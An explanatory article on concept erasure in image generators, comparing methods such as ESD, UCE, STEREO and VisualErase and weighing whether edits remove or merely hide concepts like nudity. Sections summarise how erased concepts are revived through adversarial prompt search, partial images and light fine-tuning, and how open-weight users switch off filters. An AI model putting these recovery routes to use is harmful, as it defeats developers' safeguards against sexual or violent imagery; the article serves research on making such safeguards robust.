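# Can harmful visual concepts be removed from image generators, or only hidden?

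## How an image generator learns a concept, and what removing one could mean

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Developers build one by training neural networks on hundreds of millions of captioned images, and the resulting model can draw most of what recurs in them. In this field, a concept is anything recognisable that an image can show, such as a dog, Van Gogh's style, a film star's face or nudity.

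Developers want to keep their generators from drawing some of these concepts, especially sexual and violent ones. They can filter pictures of the concept out of the training data. They can change the trained model so that it stops producing the concept, which researchers call concept erasure. Or they can leave the model unchanged and screen users' prompts and the pictures it generates. People loosely call all three "removing" the concept, but their effects on the model are very different. Understanding those differences requires some knowledge of how a generator learns a concept.

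### Training on captioned images

Most current generators have three parts. The text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that guide the denoiser, which turns random noise into an image step by step. An image compressor lets the denoiser work on a small grid of numbers instead of the pixels of the full-size image, then expands the finished grid into a picture. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes this arrangement in Stable Diffusion, the open model researchers have used for much of their work on erasure. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes the same three parts in a newer model.

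To train Lens, an image generator from May 2026, Microsoft kept about 800 million images after discarding, among others, those that were broken, blurred, watermarked or "not safe for work" (*Lens*, 2026). GPT-4.1, a commercial language model that can also read images, wrote a caption for each, averaging 109 words. Captions this long cover objects, colours, positions, actions and background, so training ties a concept to many words besides its own name. Lens's text encoder is GPT-OSS, a ready-made language model with 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a network), and its compressor came from another generator. The team left both unchanged and trained only the denoiser.

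In one training step, the training program takes a compressed image, blends it with random noise in a random proportion, and gives the blend to the denoiser together with the encoded caption. In a classic diffusion model, the denoiser predicts the noise in the blend. In a flow model such as Lens, it predicts the direction straight from the noise to the image. *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance of Flow Matching via Manifold Projection* (2026) sets out the arithmetic. Suppose the noise and the image are just two numbers each, (−1, 2) for the noise and (3, 0) for the image. An even blend is (1, 1), and the direction from noise to image is (3, 0) − (−1, 2) = (4, −2). If the denoiser predicts (3, −1), it is off by one in each place, so the squared error is 2. The training program then adjusts the denoiser's parameters slightly to reduce that error.

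In the first of two main training stages, the Lens team made 400,000 such adjustments, each on a batch of 3,072 images. Nobody marks which part of a picture is the dog. The denoiser's predictions improve only as its parameters come to reflect what pictures with "dog" in the caption tend to look like, and what fur, legs and grass look like in general. What it learns about fur and legs also applies to many other concepts, which is one reason nobody can simply remove the concept of a dog.

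An image generator also uses what its text encoder learned from other data. The Lens captions describe their images only in English, yet the model also follows prompts in Chinese and French, because the language model that encodes prompts for the denoiser had already learned those languages. A prompt can therefore call up a concept with a word that the captions never used for it.

### Drawing, and the push towards the prompt

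To make an image, the program starts from pure noise. The denoiser predicts a direction, the program takes a small step in that direction, and the denoiser predicts again from the new position. Lens repeats this 20 times by default. Most generators also amplify the prompt's influence at each step, a technique called guidance.

The usual method comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training, the program drops the caption from a random share of the examples, so that one network learns to predict both with a prompt and without one. During drawing, the network makes both predictions at every step, and the program combines them:

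guided prediction = unprompted prediction + weight × (prompted prediction − unprompted prediction)

Kim and Qi write the formula this way. Ho and Salimans use an equivalent version whose weight is lower by one. In Kim and Qi's version, a weight of 1 leaves only the prompted prediction, which amounts to no guidance, as *CFG-Zero* (2025) points out. Higher weights magnify the difference the prompt makes.

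Suppose a "picture" consists of two numbers, currently (0.2, 0.6). The denoiser predicts (1.0, 0.5) without the prompt and (1.4, 0.2) with it, a difference of (0.4, −0.3). A guidance weight of 5, the setting in Lens, increases that difference to (2.0, −1.5). Adding it to the prediction without the prompt gives a guided prediction of (3.0, −1.0). If all 20 steps are equally long, the program adds a twentieth of this, (0.15, −0.05), and the picture moves to (0.35, 0.55). Without guidance, the program would use the prediction with the prompt as it is, and the picture would move to (0.27, 0.61), so the second number would go up instead of down.

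Suppose someone edits the model so that the word "dog" makes no difference, and the prompted prediction is also (1.0, 0.5). The bracket in the formula is then zero, so no weight, however large, will produce a dog. The model still produces a picture because the unprompted prediction still guides the denoising. But the edit may have changed only the denoiser's response to one word, leaving intact everything the denoiser has learned about ears and fur.

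Some fast generators skip guidance. Lens-Turbo, a version of Lens trained to generate an image in four steps, uses only the prompted prediction. A safeguard that alters the guidance formula cannot be applied to such a model.

### Why a concept has no single place in the model

A concept depends on several parts of an image generator. The text encoder connects a word with its meaning, certain layers of the denoiser connect words with regions of the picture, and the denoiser as a whole holds general knowledge of shapes, textures and layouts.

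In Stable Diffusion, separate layers called cross-attention layers connect words with regions of the picture. *Localized Text-to-Image Generation for Free via Cross Attention Control* (2023) explains that, for each block of the picture, these layers compute how much weight each word of the prompt gets. Self-attention layers relate the blocks to one another without using the words.

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, used causal tracing to find which of Stable Diffusion's layers matter for which kinds of concept. They scrambled the words for a concept, such as "Van Gogh", until the model no longer drew it. Then they copied the activity of one layer at a time from an undisturbed run into the scrambled one and checked whether the concept came back. The layers that could restore a concept were scattered among the denoiser's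 70 layers and differed by the kind of concept. The first self-attention layer, for example, restored styles but not objects, colours or actions. To the team's surprise, the cross-attention layers mattered little, apart from one that helped with actions. In the text encoder, by contrast, a single early layer, at the last word of the concept's name, was enough to restore all four kinds.

That makes the text encoder an appealing place to edit, and Basu and colleagues could change a concept there in under a second. Such an edit alters how the generator encodes the concept's name but leaves the denoiser unchanged.

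The denoiser can also determine details that the prompt leaves out. The prompt "a photo of flowers" doesn't specify a colour, but the flowers in the picture still have one. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, generated pictures from vague prompts like this one and used a classifier to label them. They then trained linear probes, which are very simple statistical models, to predict the label from the activity in each layer. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the probes did better on self-attention layers than on cross-attention layers. Adjusting the activity in two to four self-attention layers was enough to shift the apparent sex, age or race of the people in the pictures. So a concept can appear in a picture even when it isn't in the prompt, and an edit confined to the layers that process words may miss the layers where this happens.

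Concepts also differ in how widely the effect of erasing them is spread across a model's layers. In *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied 100 artists' styles, 100 celebrities and 100 objects. They transplanted cross-attention layers from an edited model into the original, one at a time, to see which layers were responsible for the erasure. For celebrities, a few layers accounted for most of the effect, while for styles and objects it was more dispersed. It was also more dispersed for "dog" than for "corgi". The more dispersed the effect, the more of the concept tended to survive the edit. This is a correlation and covers only cross-attention layers, so it is better evidence of where edits take effect than of where the model stores the concept.

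Nearly all of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion, and newer generators have a different structure. In Lens, text and image pass together through all 48 blocks of the denoiser, with no separate layers for connecting the two. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) looks for the blocks that contribute most to a concept in these newer models, and suppresses the concept by giving those blocks a neutral prompt. This is some evidence of localisation, but the method measures where the prompt feeds a concept into the picture, not where the denoiser stores what it has learned about shapes.

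*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that nobody can pick out and delete the parameters that hold one piece of information in a trained model, as they could a record in a database.

### Changing a trained model, and who is able to

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small set of images, using the procedure described above. A developer can fine-tune a generator to stop drawing a concept, and anyone who has the model's parameters can fine-tune it to start drawing the concept, or to start again.

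They also do not have to change or share the whole model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that keeps the original parameters fixed and trains only a small correction to them. The parameters of a layer form a large grid of numbers, and the correction is the product of two thin grids. A large grid with 4,096 numbers on each side holds about 16.8 million numbers, while two thin grids that are four numbers wide hold about 33,000 between them. For GPT-3, a language model, the method cut the file that stores a fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Such a file is called an adaptor, or LoRA, and users can add it to the model, subtract it or swap it for another. Zaleska and colleagues used the same method on Stable Diffusion to change which kinds of people it draws when the prompt does not specify.

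How a developer releases a model determines who can change it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as Stable Diffusion or Qwen-Image, run it and change its parameters. A hosted model, such as OpenAI's GPT Image, stays on the developer's computers, and people can use it only through the developer's service. The developer can therefore screen or rewrite each prompt, inspect each picture before the user sees it, and tighten these safeguards at short notice. Users of an open-weight model can switch off any safeguards the developer built around it. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a policy report on open-weight AI, stresses that nobody can contain such a model after its release.

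Open-weight generators can now rival hosted ones. On GenEval, which tests whether pictures show the right objects, colours and positions, *Lens* reports that the open-weight model Lens scored 0.930 and GPT Image 1 scored 0.840. On a broader benchmark, Google's hosted Nano Banana 2.0 scored slightly higher than Lens, 0.578 to 0.557. Someone whom a hosted service turns away can therefore use a capable open-weight generator instead, where the only lasting safeguard is whatever the developer did to the model itself.

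### Four claims behind the word "removed"

A developer who announces the removal of a concept could mean any of four things:

1. The model does not draw the concept when the prompt asks for it by name.
2. The model does not draw the concept under any input.
3. Nothing inside the model still represents the concept.
4. Teaching the concept back costs as much as teaching it to a model that never had it.

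It is easy to test whether an edited model still produces a concept when asked for it by name. Testers enter prompts that contain the name, and an image classifier counts how often the concept appears. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) did this for seven ways of editing Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten objects, including churches, golf balls and parachutes, and three artists' styles. The classifier found the erased concept in an average of 0% to 4.4% of the pictures, depending on the method. The study did not test concepts such as nudity or violence, so it doesn't show whether these results carry over to them.

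The edited models usually drew a good picture of something else. Lu and colleagues explain why this doesn't show that the concept has gone. A generator also returns a coherent picture when the prompt is a string of random letters, because the denoiser turns noise into an image whatever the text encoder sends it. A landscape in place of a dog would be expected from a model that can no longer draw dogs, but also from one that can still draw them well and now steers away from them. The landscape therefore supports the claim about names but doesn't prove any of the other three.

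No test can establish that a concept never reappears, because there are endlessly many possible inputs. Testers can only look for an input that brings it back. They can run an automatic search, which usually requires access to the model's parameters. They can supply visual context, such as a picture with a piece missing or one that the unedited model has half finished. Or they can add extra noise while the model generates an image, so that it explores a wider range of possibilities than usual. Lu and colleagues tried all of these and found that a model could withstand one and fail another. One edited model that held up well against the automatic search still filled in a recognisable *Starry Night* when given the rest of the painting.

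That last result may partly reflect the surrounding canvas, which already shows Van Gogh's style. A model with no training on Van Gogh might continue the swirls too. The classifier scores for this test have a similar weakness, because the classifier judged the whole picture, including the part the testers supplied. It recognised the concept in 62% to 69% of cases for the edited models, against 78% for the unedited one. A fairer test would give the same incomplete pictures to a model that never learned the concept, and count only what the edited model adds beyond what that model produces.

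To test the claim that nothing inside the generator represents the concept, researchers have to examine the network's activity as well as its pictures. They can do this with linear probes like those of Zaleska and colleagues. If a probe can still detect from a layer's activity that the prompt or the half-drawn picture involves a dog, some representation has survived. That does not show that the model could draw a dog from it, and if the probe finds nothing, it may only have been too simple. Taken literally, the claim may never be true of a generator like Lens, because its text encoder is a general language model that will go on representing the word "dog" whatever happens to the denoiser. The claim is more sensible when limited to the denoiser.

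To measure how easily an edited model relearns a concept, testers fine-tune it on pictures of the concept and record how soon the concept returns. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) did this for two well-known erasure methods, and the concepts reappeared in high quality after slight further training. A quick return suggests that the edit left much of the concept in place, but a capable generator also learns new concepts quickly by combining features it can already draw, such as fur and legs. Interpreting the speed therefore requires a comparison with a model that never had the concept and is fine-tuned the same way. A slow return can also mislead. Kim and Qi describe a method that prepares a model to resist unwanted fine-tuning, and such a model could be slow to produce a concept again even if the edit never removed it.

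The proper comparison, then, is with a model trained from scratch without the concept. Training one takes a lot of computing. *Lens* presents its model as requiring relatively little, and it still took 192,000 hours on A100 chips, or about two months for 128 of them. Even retraining from scratch does not guarantee that a model cannot produce the concept, although researchers often call it the "gold standard" of unlearning. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model that never saw a copyrighted image of Spider-Man might still produce something that resembles him, because generators go beyond the exact contents of their training data. Such a model would meet the fourth claim by definition but could fail the second, so a later claim does not necessarily include the earlier ones.

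A concept is hidden if ordinary prompts no longer produce it but someone can still recover it from what the model retains. It is removed if recovering it takes about as much information or effort as teaching it to a model that never learned it.

Some researchers think a developer can edit a trained model so that it forgets a concept in this stronger sense, while others think editing only hides the concept. A third view is that the developer has to deal with the concept during training, before the model learns it. A fourth is that hiding the concept is enough as long as the developer controls the service.

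## The view that a trained model can be edited to forget

Researchers develop concept erasure as an alternative to retraining. A developer could filter a concept out of the training data and train the model again, but often learns of a problem only after the model is finished, when an artist objects to imitations or users find that the model copies a photograph. Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) argue in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that creators should be able to opt out at any time, and that retraining a large model for every request would take too much computing. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026) still give the computing needed for retraining as the main reason for editing in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*.

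Retraining on filtered data may also fall short. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers filtered explicit images out of the training data and spent 150,000 GPU-hours on training. The researchers tested the model on I2P, a benchmark of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. A nudity detector flagged 417 of the results, compared with 796 for the older Stable Diffusion 1.4.

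A filter around the model costs much less, but users of an open-weight model can switch it off, as they did with the program that blacked out explicit pictures in the first Stable Diffusion. An edit changes the parameters themselves, so every copy of the edited model includes it and there is no separate component to delete. Gandikota and colleagues concluded that their edit "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Kumari and colleagues, writing in the same month, were more cautious, accepting that anyone with the parameters could teach the model a removed concept again and that an unexpected prompt might still produce it.

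### Steering away from the concept

Gandikota and colleagues call their method Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD. It uses guidance in reverse, training the model so that a prompt naming the concept pushes the picture away from it:

new prompted prediction = unprompted prediction − weight × (prompted prediction − unprompted prediction)

Both predictions on the right come from the original model, and the bracketed term is how far the concept shifts the prediction. Suppose the original model predicts (1.0, 0.5) without a prompt and (1.4, 0.2) for "dog", as in the earlier example. The shift is (0.4, −0.3). With a weight of 1, the new target is (1.0, 0.5) − (0.4, −0.3) = (0.6, 0.8), which is the old "dog" prediction reflected through the unprompted one. A weight of 3 moves the target further from the old prediction, to (−0.2, 1.4).

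Guidance then amplifies the shift away from the concept. If the edited model has learned the target (0.6, 0.8) and its unprompted prediction is still (1.0, 0.5), a guidance weight of 5 gives (1.0, 0.5) + 5 × (−0.4, 0.3) = (−1.0, 2.0), whereas the original model gave (3.0, −1.0).

This training needs only the word "dog", not pictures of dogs. The program keeps two copies of the model, one frozen and one that it edits. The edited copy starts a picture from the prompt "dog" and stops partway. The frozen copy makes its two predictions for that unfinished picture, and the program combines them into the target. The program then adjusts the edited copy to bring its prediction closer to the target. Gandikota and colleagues made 1,000 such adjustments per concept.

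The researchers chose which layers to edit based on the concept they wanted to remove. A version called ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, which respond to the words of the prompt. It suits artists' styles, which users usually request by name. ESD-u changes the rest of the denoiser and suits nudity, which can appear in images even when the prompt doesn't mention it. This edit is broader, and when the researchers used it to remove Van Gogh's style, it also altered the styles of other artists.

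On Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the I2P prompts, ESD-u reduced the number of pictures flagged for nudity from 796 to 134. Higher weights removed more nudity but did more damage to pictures of ordinary objects:

| Weight | Reduction in nudity | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

The team also made ten models, each with one object erased, and had a classifier label 500 pictures of every object. On average it recognised the erased object in 12.6% of pictures, down from 78.2%. Erasure worked least well on churches, which the classifier still recognised in 54.2% of pictures, because the edit tended to remove the crosses and leave the building. Recognition of the other nine objects also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2% on average. Erasing the French horn worked almost perfectly, but recognition of the remaining objects dropped to 49.4%.

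For styles, the team asked 13 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that a picture came from the same artist as five genuine works. Imitations by the unedited model averaged 3.21, and pictures from the edited models averaged 1.12. Even genuine works by the artist scored only 3.85, so the drop is large relative to the scores people gave, though the panel was small.

### Redirecting the concept to an anchor

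ESD specifies what the model should avoid but not what it should draw instead. The same is true of the simplest method, gradient ascent. It reverses ordinary training, adjusting the parameters to increase the denoiser's error on pictures of the unwanted concept. Kumari and colleagues tried a version that stopped rewarding error above a certain level and penalised large changes to the parameters. With longer training, the model still began to produce noisy images, and its pictures of related concepts deteriorated.

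Their own method gives the model a replacement, called an anchor, for each concept it erases. "Grumpy Cat", a cat famous on the internet, should produce an ordinary cat, and "Van Gogh painting" an ordinary painting. To erase Grumpy Cat, they had ChatGPT write 200 prompts about cats and used the original model to generate 1,000 images from them. They then made a second set of prompts by replacing "cat" with "Grumpy Cat".

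At each training step, the program adds noise to one of the cat pictures and records the model's prediction for the "cat" prompt. That prediction, say (1.2, 0.4), becomes the target for the "Grumpy Cat" prompt. The program also continues ordinary training on cats, because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat" and the edit could otherwise change the images the model produces for "cat" too. The process takes about five minutes per concept.

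Zhang and colleagues give a general objective for methods of this kind in *SELECT*. The edit should minimise

difference(edited model on the target, original model on the anchor) + λ × difference(edited model on other concepts, original model on other concepts)

The first part makes the target behave like the anchor. The second, weighted by λ, keeps other concepts as they were.

Kumari and colleagues got their clearest result with eight images that Stable Diffusion had memorised. Given the prompts that triggered them, the original model produced near-copies 60.1% of the time on average, and the edited models 0.3%. Styles were harder to erase completely without affecting others. After they erased Van Gogh's style, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced his painting, and they had to erase that phrase separately. Pictures in Monet's style also got slightly worse.

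The choice of anchor affects both problems. Zhang and colleagues erased ten concepts with the same method, varying only the anchor. Anchors that overlapped with the target left more of it in place. Unrelated anchors suppressed it more strongly but did the most damage to other concepts. The best compromise was a "sibling", a concept in the same category that lacks the target's defining features. A sibling for a corgi would be another breed of dog. Their method has a language model suggest siblings, then uses one as the anchor and adds others to a list of concepts to preserve.

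Other recent methods also use targets meant to work better than a hand-picked word. *SuMa* (2025) maps the range of the model's internal codes for a narrow concept onto the range for a similar concept, so that a garbage truck becomes a semi-trailer truck. *AEGIS* computes a target near the centre of the erased concept's meaning, on the grounds that redirecting a single prompt leaves remnants of the wider concept.

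### Calculating the edit without training

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for editing a model without further training. In each cross-attention layer, the model multiplies the code for a word by two grids of numbers. One product helps determine where in the picture the word applies, and the other helps determine what it contributes there. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) replaces these grids and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

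Call the old grid W₀ and the new one W. Let c be the code for a concept and c* the code for its replacement, such as "art" for an artist's name or an empty prompt for nudity. The new grid should minimise the sum of three terms, which *Empty SPACE* (2026) sets out as follows:

1. ‖Wc − W₀c*‖², added up over the concepts to erase. This term does the erasing, by making each concept's output match that of its replacement.
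2. ‖Wc − W₀c‖², added up over a list of concepts to preserve. This protects the concepts on the list.
3. λ‖W − W₀‖², which penalises any change to the grid. This gives some protection to everything that nobody thought to list, and it guarantees that the calculation has a solution.

Only the first two terms appear explicitly in the original paper. All the terms are squared errors, so a formula gives the best grid directly, much as in fitting a straight line to a set of points. The calculation takes under a minute.

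A small example shows why the edit usually ends in a compromise. Suppose the code for "art" is (1, 0), for "Monet" (0, 1) and for "Van Gogh" (1, 1), and the old grid passes every code through unchanged. The edit should make "Van Gogh" give (1, 0), like "art", and leave the other two outputs as they are. But the layer only multiplies and adds, and the code for "Van Gogh" is the sum of the other two codes, so its output must be the sum of theirs. If those two stay the same, "Van Gogh" must still give (1, 1), so no grid can meet all three targets. Without the third term, the best grid misses each target by a third, giving (1, ⅓) for "Van Gogh", (1, −⅓) for "art" and (0, ⅔) for "Monet".

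Real codes contain hundreds of numbers, which leaves much more room for edits, and the published results for small edits are good. When UCE was tested on the ten objects used in the ESD paper, the classifier recognised the erased object in 2.6% of pictures on average. It recognised the other objects in 79.8%, slightly above the original model's 78.2%. UCE did better than ESD-u on both measures.

Erasing too many concepts can damage a model's general abilities. Gandikota and colleagues erased growing numbers of artists from a list of 1,000 while preserving the rest, then tested the model on general prompts. They used the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt (higher is better), and FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real photographs (lower is better). After they erased 100 artists, the CLIP score fell from 31.32 to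 30.08 and FID rose from 14.49 to 15.09. After 500, the scores were 21.06 and 72.40, and the model had become much worse at drawing anything. The team suggests that a generator needs a critical mass of artists to keep its general abilities.

UCE was also weaker on nudity, reducing detections on the I2P prompts by 49%, compared with 64% for ESD-u. The earlier paper had reported 83% for ESD-u on the same prompts with the same detector, so the details of a test can change a result by almost 20 points. Rankings that combine figures from several papers may therefore be misleading.

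Later work builds on the same calculation. *Empty SPACE* repeats it in a way that produces a sparse grid, one with many zeros. MACE trains a separate adaptor for each concept and merges them with a closed-form calculation. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), MACE can erase up to 100 concepts at once, but training all the adaptors takes a lot of computation.

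### Searching for what brings the concept back

Developers of these methods soon faced inputs that revived an erased concept. Newer methods search for such inputs and train the model against them, which is called adversarial training. RECE uses UCE's tools to calculate the code most likely to bring the concept back and redirect it to something harmless, then repeats the process. AdvUnlearn alternates between search and training, and uses a separate collection of material to protect the model's other abilities.

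In *STEREO*, Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) argue that this back-and-forth is too demanding for one model, which must resist a growing list of inputs while still drawing everything else well. They split the work into two stages. In the first, they alternate between erasing the concept and searching for a code that revives it, solely to collect these codes. In the second, they return to the original model and erase the concept once, using all the codes they collected. The training target extends the guidance formula to several prompts, with a positive weight for a harmless anchor and negative weights for the concept and the collected codes.

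*TRCE* addresses a related weakness, which is that prompts can imply a malicious concept through metaphor without naming it. Like STEREO, it works in two stages and tries to preserve the model's normal abilities.

All these methods still work through prompts, or through codes that replace them. In *VISUALERASE*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to change what the denoiser does with the picture itself. They edit the concept out of pictures that contain it: a Van Gogh painting becomes a realistic scene, a celebrity's face becomes an invented one, and a nude figure gets clothes. They then train the denoiser to turn a noisy version of each original picture into its edited version.

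The program trains the denoiser to produce the edited picture by giving it a false value for the noise. In the earlier training example, an even blend of the noise (−1, 2) and the image (3, 0) gave (1, 1). Suppose the edited picture is (2, 1). An even blend of (2, 1) and (0, 1) is also (1, 1), so the program trains the denoiser to predict (0, 1) as the noise, and removing that noise leaves the edited picture. The program does this with both the prompt and an empty one, so the change does not depend on any word. It also trains the denoiser to treat the edited pictures exactly as the original model would, to protect everything else in them.

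Xiang and colleagues compared the methods by using each to erase Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The first column gives the share of pictures generated from ordinary prompts for his style that a classifier still attributed to him. The other two columns measure general quality.

| Model | Van Gogh recognised | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 76% | 14.0 | 26.6 |
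| ESD | 2% | 14.5 | 25.9 |
| Kumari and colleagues' method | 12% | 14.0 | 26.5 |
| MACE | 4% | 12.4 | 23.5 |
| RECE | 18% | 13.8 | 26.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0% | 14.1 | 26.2 |
| STEREO | 0% | 15.8 | 26.0 |
| VisualErase | 0% | 14.7 | 26.5 |

STEREO suppressed the style completely but had the worst FID, which fits the complaint in *SuMa* that STEREO's robustness reduces image quality. MACE had the best FID and the worst CLIP score. Its pictures looked realistic but followed their prompts less well, so neither score is enough on its own to judge a method.

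Xiang and colleagues also report that the most successful of seven recovery attacks on VisualErase worked 0% of the time for Van Gogh, 8% for Taylor Swift and 0.1% for nudity. Lu and colleagues distinguish edits that make a model avoid a concept from edits that destroy its ability to draw it, and VisualErase aims to do the second. The figures come from VisualErase's developers and cover three concepts, but they are the best recent evidence for the view that editing can do more than change which images a word produces.

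### Sparing similar concepts

General scores like FID and CLIP can miss damage close to the erased concept. So can a test on ten objects as different as churches, golf balls and French horns. Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, erased single breeds of dog and species of flower from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and checked whether a classifier still recognised the others. The unedited model scored 100% on both measures. These are the results for two breeds, the bluetick hound and the Chesapeake Bay retriever:

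| Method | Bluetick still recognised | Other breeds recognised | Retriever still recognised | Other breeds recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 4% | 48.0% | 32% | 41.9% |
| UCE | 0% | 56.7% | 4% | 49.1% |
| MACE | 0% | 45.6% | 0% | 42.6% |
| RECE | 0% | 73.3% | 0% | 61.5% |
| Shi and colleagues' method (NLCE) | 0% | 75.9% | 16% | 79.1% |

UCE had seemed to leave other objects untouched, but it roughly halved the model's accuracy on other dog breeds. NLCE weakens the part of the internal code that belongs to the target and strengthens the parts that belong to its neighbours. It then finds the regions of the picture where traces of the target remain and blanks out the model's activity there. NLCE preserved the other breeds better than any older method in the table, but it also left more of the retriever than UCE, MACE or RECE did.

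Upman and colleagues use a cartoon example to explain why removing one concept damages related ones. Many cartoon characters share some of the features that the word "Snoopy" adds to a picture, so a method that removes all of those features also takes the shared ones from Mickey Mouse. Their method, CARE, first records what some of the concepts to be kept add to a picture, then focuses the removal on what distinguishes the target.

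Suppose two numbers describe each character, the first for features that cartoon characters share and the second for features specific to Snoopy. Snoopy is (3, 1) and Mickey is (3, 0). Removing everything in Mickey that points in Snoopy's direction leaves (0.3, −0.9), so Mickey loses almost all of the shared features. If the concept to keep is recorded as (2, 0) and the adjustable setting is 0.5, CARE's formula changes the direction of removal from (3, 1) to about (0.67, 2). Mickey then ends up at (2.7, −0.9), with most of the shared features intact.

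In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, CARE lowered the CLIP score for Snoopy from 28.51 to 19.42, where a lower score means less of Snoopy in the picture. The FID for Mickey, which here measures collateral change, was 4.43, compared with 38.44 for Kumari and colleagues' method and 118.01 for MACE. Erasing several characters together was harder. When Snoopy and Mickey were both among the characters to be erased, CARE lowered Mickey's CLIP score only from 26.57 to 22.55, while AdaVD, an earlier method, lowered it to 19.93.

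*Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) keeps ESD's training target but gives the model blends of many descriptions of the concept, together with reference pictures. The descriptions are meant to catch wordings that a single name would miss, and the pictures are meant to separate the concept from things that only look like it. The paper also proposes a score for how well a model can still draw these lookalikes, since a model edited to forget guns, for example, should still be able to draw a camera.

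More precise methods can lose the original advantage of editing, which is that users can't easily switch it off. NLCE and CARE both intervene while the model is generating an image, and CARE changes no parameters. Someone who downloads the model could leave out the extra code, just as users of the first Stable Diffusion switched off its filter. ESD, UCE, STEREO and VisualErase do not have this weakness, because their edits are in the parameters.

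### Moving to newer generators

Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. Shi, Upman and Xiang, each with colleagues, used it for these comparisons in 2026. Their results are therefore easy to compare with older ones, but they provide little evidence about current generators.

Some methods should carry over to other image generators better than others. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* says UCE can be applied to any model whose cross-attention layers use the kind of grids it edits. MACE depends on removing noise step by step, so it does not work on autoregressive models, which build a picture piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence. A generator like Lens poses a problem for UCE because it has no separate cross-attention layers to edit.

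Editing the text encoder avoids some of this redesign. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder, and Kim and Qi point out that an edited version can be reused in any other generator that relies on the same encoder. The edit doesn't help with generators like Lens that use a different encoder.

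## The view that editing only hides the concept

The dispute over concept erasure began in 2023, when researchers showed they could get around all seven erasure methods they tested without changing the edited models' parameters. Critics have since used that result to argue more broadly that an edit breaks the link from a word to an image but leaves the model able to generate the image.

The usual goal of an edit gives this argument some support. Ping Liu and Chi Zhang, in *Erased or Dormant?*, define that goal as leaving the model no chance of producing a picture of the concept for any prompt on a chosen list. The definition doesn't cover other prompts or later changes to the model's parameters. An edit could meet the goal for churches without changing what the denoiser has learned about towers and stone walls. It may even have to preserve most of that, because developers want the model to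 keep drawing castles and town halls.

Liu and Zhang propose a strict test under which a concept is not genuinely removed if a small change to the parameters and the prompt gives it any probability above zero. A model never trained on images of churches might also fail this test, because a small change could be enough to make it generate one. Lu and colleagues sketch a proof with a similar weakness. It shows that an erased concept has some chance of reappearing when fresh noise enters the generation process, but it assumes that a trace of the concept survived, and the chance could be as small as one in a billion. The case that editing only hides concepts therefore depends on experiments.

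### Reversing an edit with a little training

Liu and Zhang tested ESD, which trains a model to steer away from a concept, and UCE, which recalculates the grids of numbers that connect words with the picture. They used each method to erase ten objects and five painters' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Then they trained the edited models a little further in two ways, both of which require access to the parameters. One used a small set of pictures of the concept, while the other relied only on a model's own predictions.

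A classifier then looked for the erased objects. These are the average shares of pictures in which it recognised them:

| Editing method | Unedited model | After the edit | After training without pictures | After training with pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

ESD had erased the objects almost completely, but training without pictures brought them back to slightly above their original level. Recovery took about four minutes when training with pictures and six without, on a single graphics card. But Liu and Zhang timed it only for cassette players, which the unedited model drew recognisably in 6.75% of its pictures, so there was little to restore.

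Their explanation is that these edits make small, local changes to the parameters, so the edited model stays close to the original and a short round of training can undo the difference. UCE fits this account, since its formula penalises any change to the grids.

The recovery figures are less conclusive than they look. *Erased or Dormant?* is unclear about which model made the target predictions for the training without pictures. Its notation indicates the original, unedited model, but its discussion of the results refers to signals inside the edited ones. If the original model supplied the targets, the training in effect taught the edited model to draw churches again, and the 76.7% is weak evidence of what the edited model had kept.

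When the training includes pictures, the pictures also supply information. For the painters, Liu and Zhang measured how well the results matched a description of the style. Caravaggio's score was 0.226 in the unedited model, 0.099 after ESD and 0.971 after training on pictures. A model can't recover more than it once had, so if the last score is right, most of it must reflect new learning, although Liu and Zhang describe such results as restoration beyond the original level. Further training could also make a concept less recognisable. Golf balls were recognisable in 68.5% of generated pictures after UCE, but in only 15% after training on pictures of golf balls.

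Liu and Zhang did not give the same training to a model that had never learned the concept, which would have helped show whether the concept was being recovered or learned anew. Siddiqui made that comparison in *From Dormant to Deleted*, but with image classifiers instead of generators. After unlearning, the classifiers' accuracy on a set of training images they were meant to forget was around 50%. Further training on only the images they were meant to keep raised it to nearly 100%. A classifier retrained from scratch without the forgotten images stayed at 50% after the same further training.

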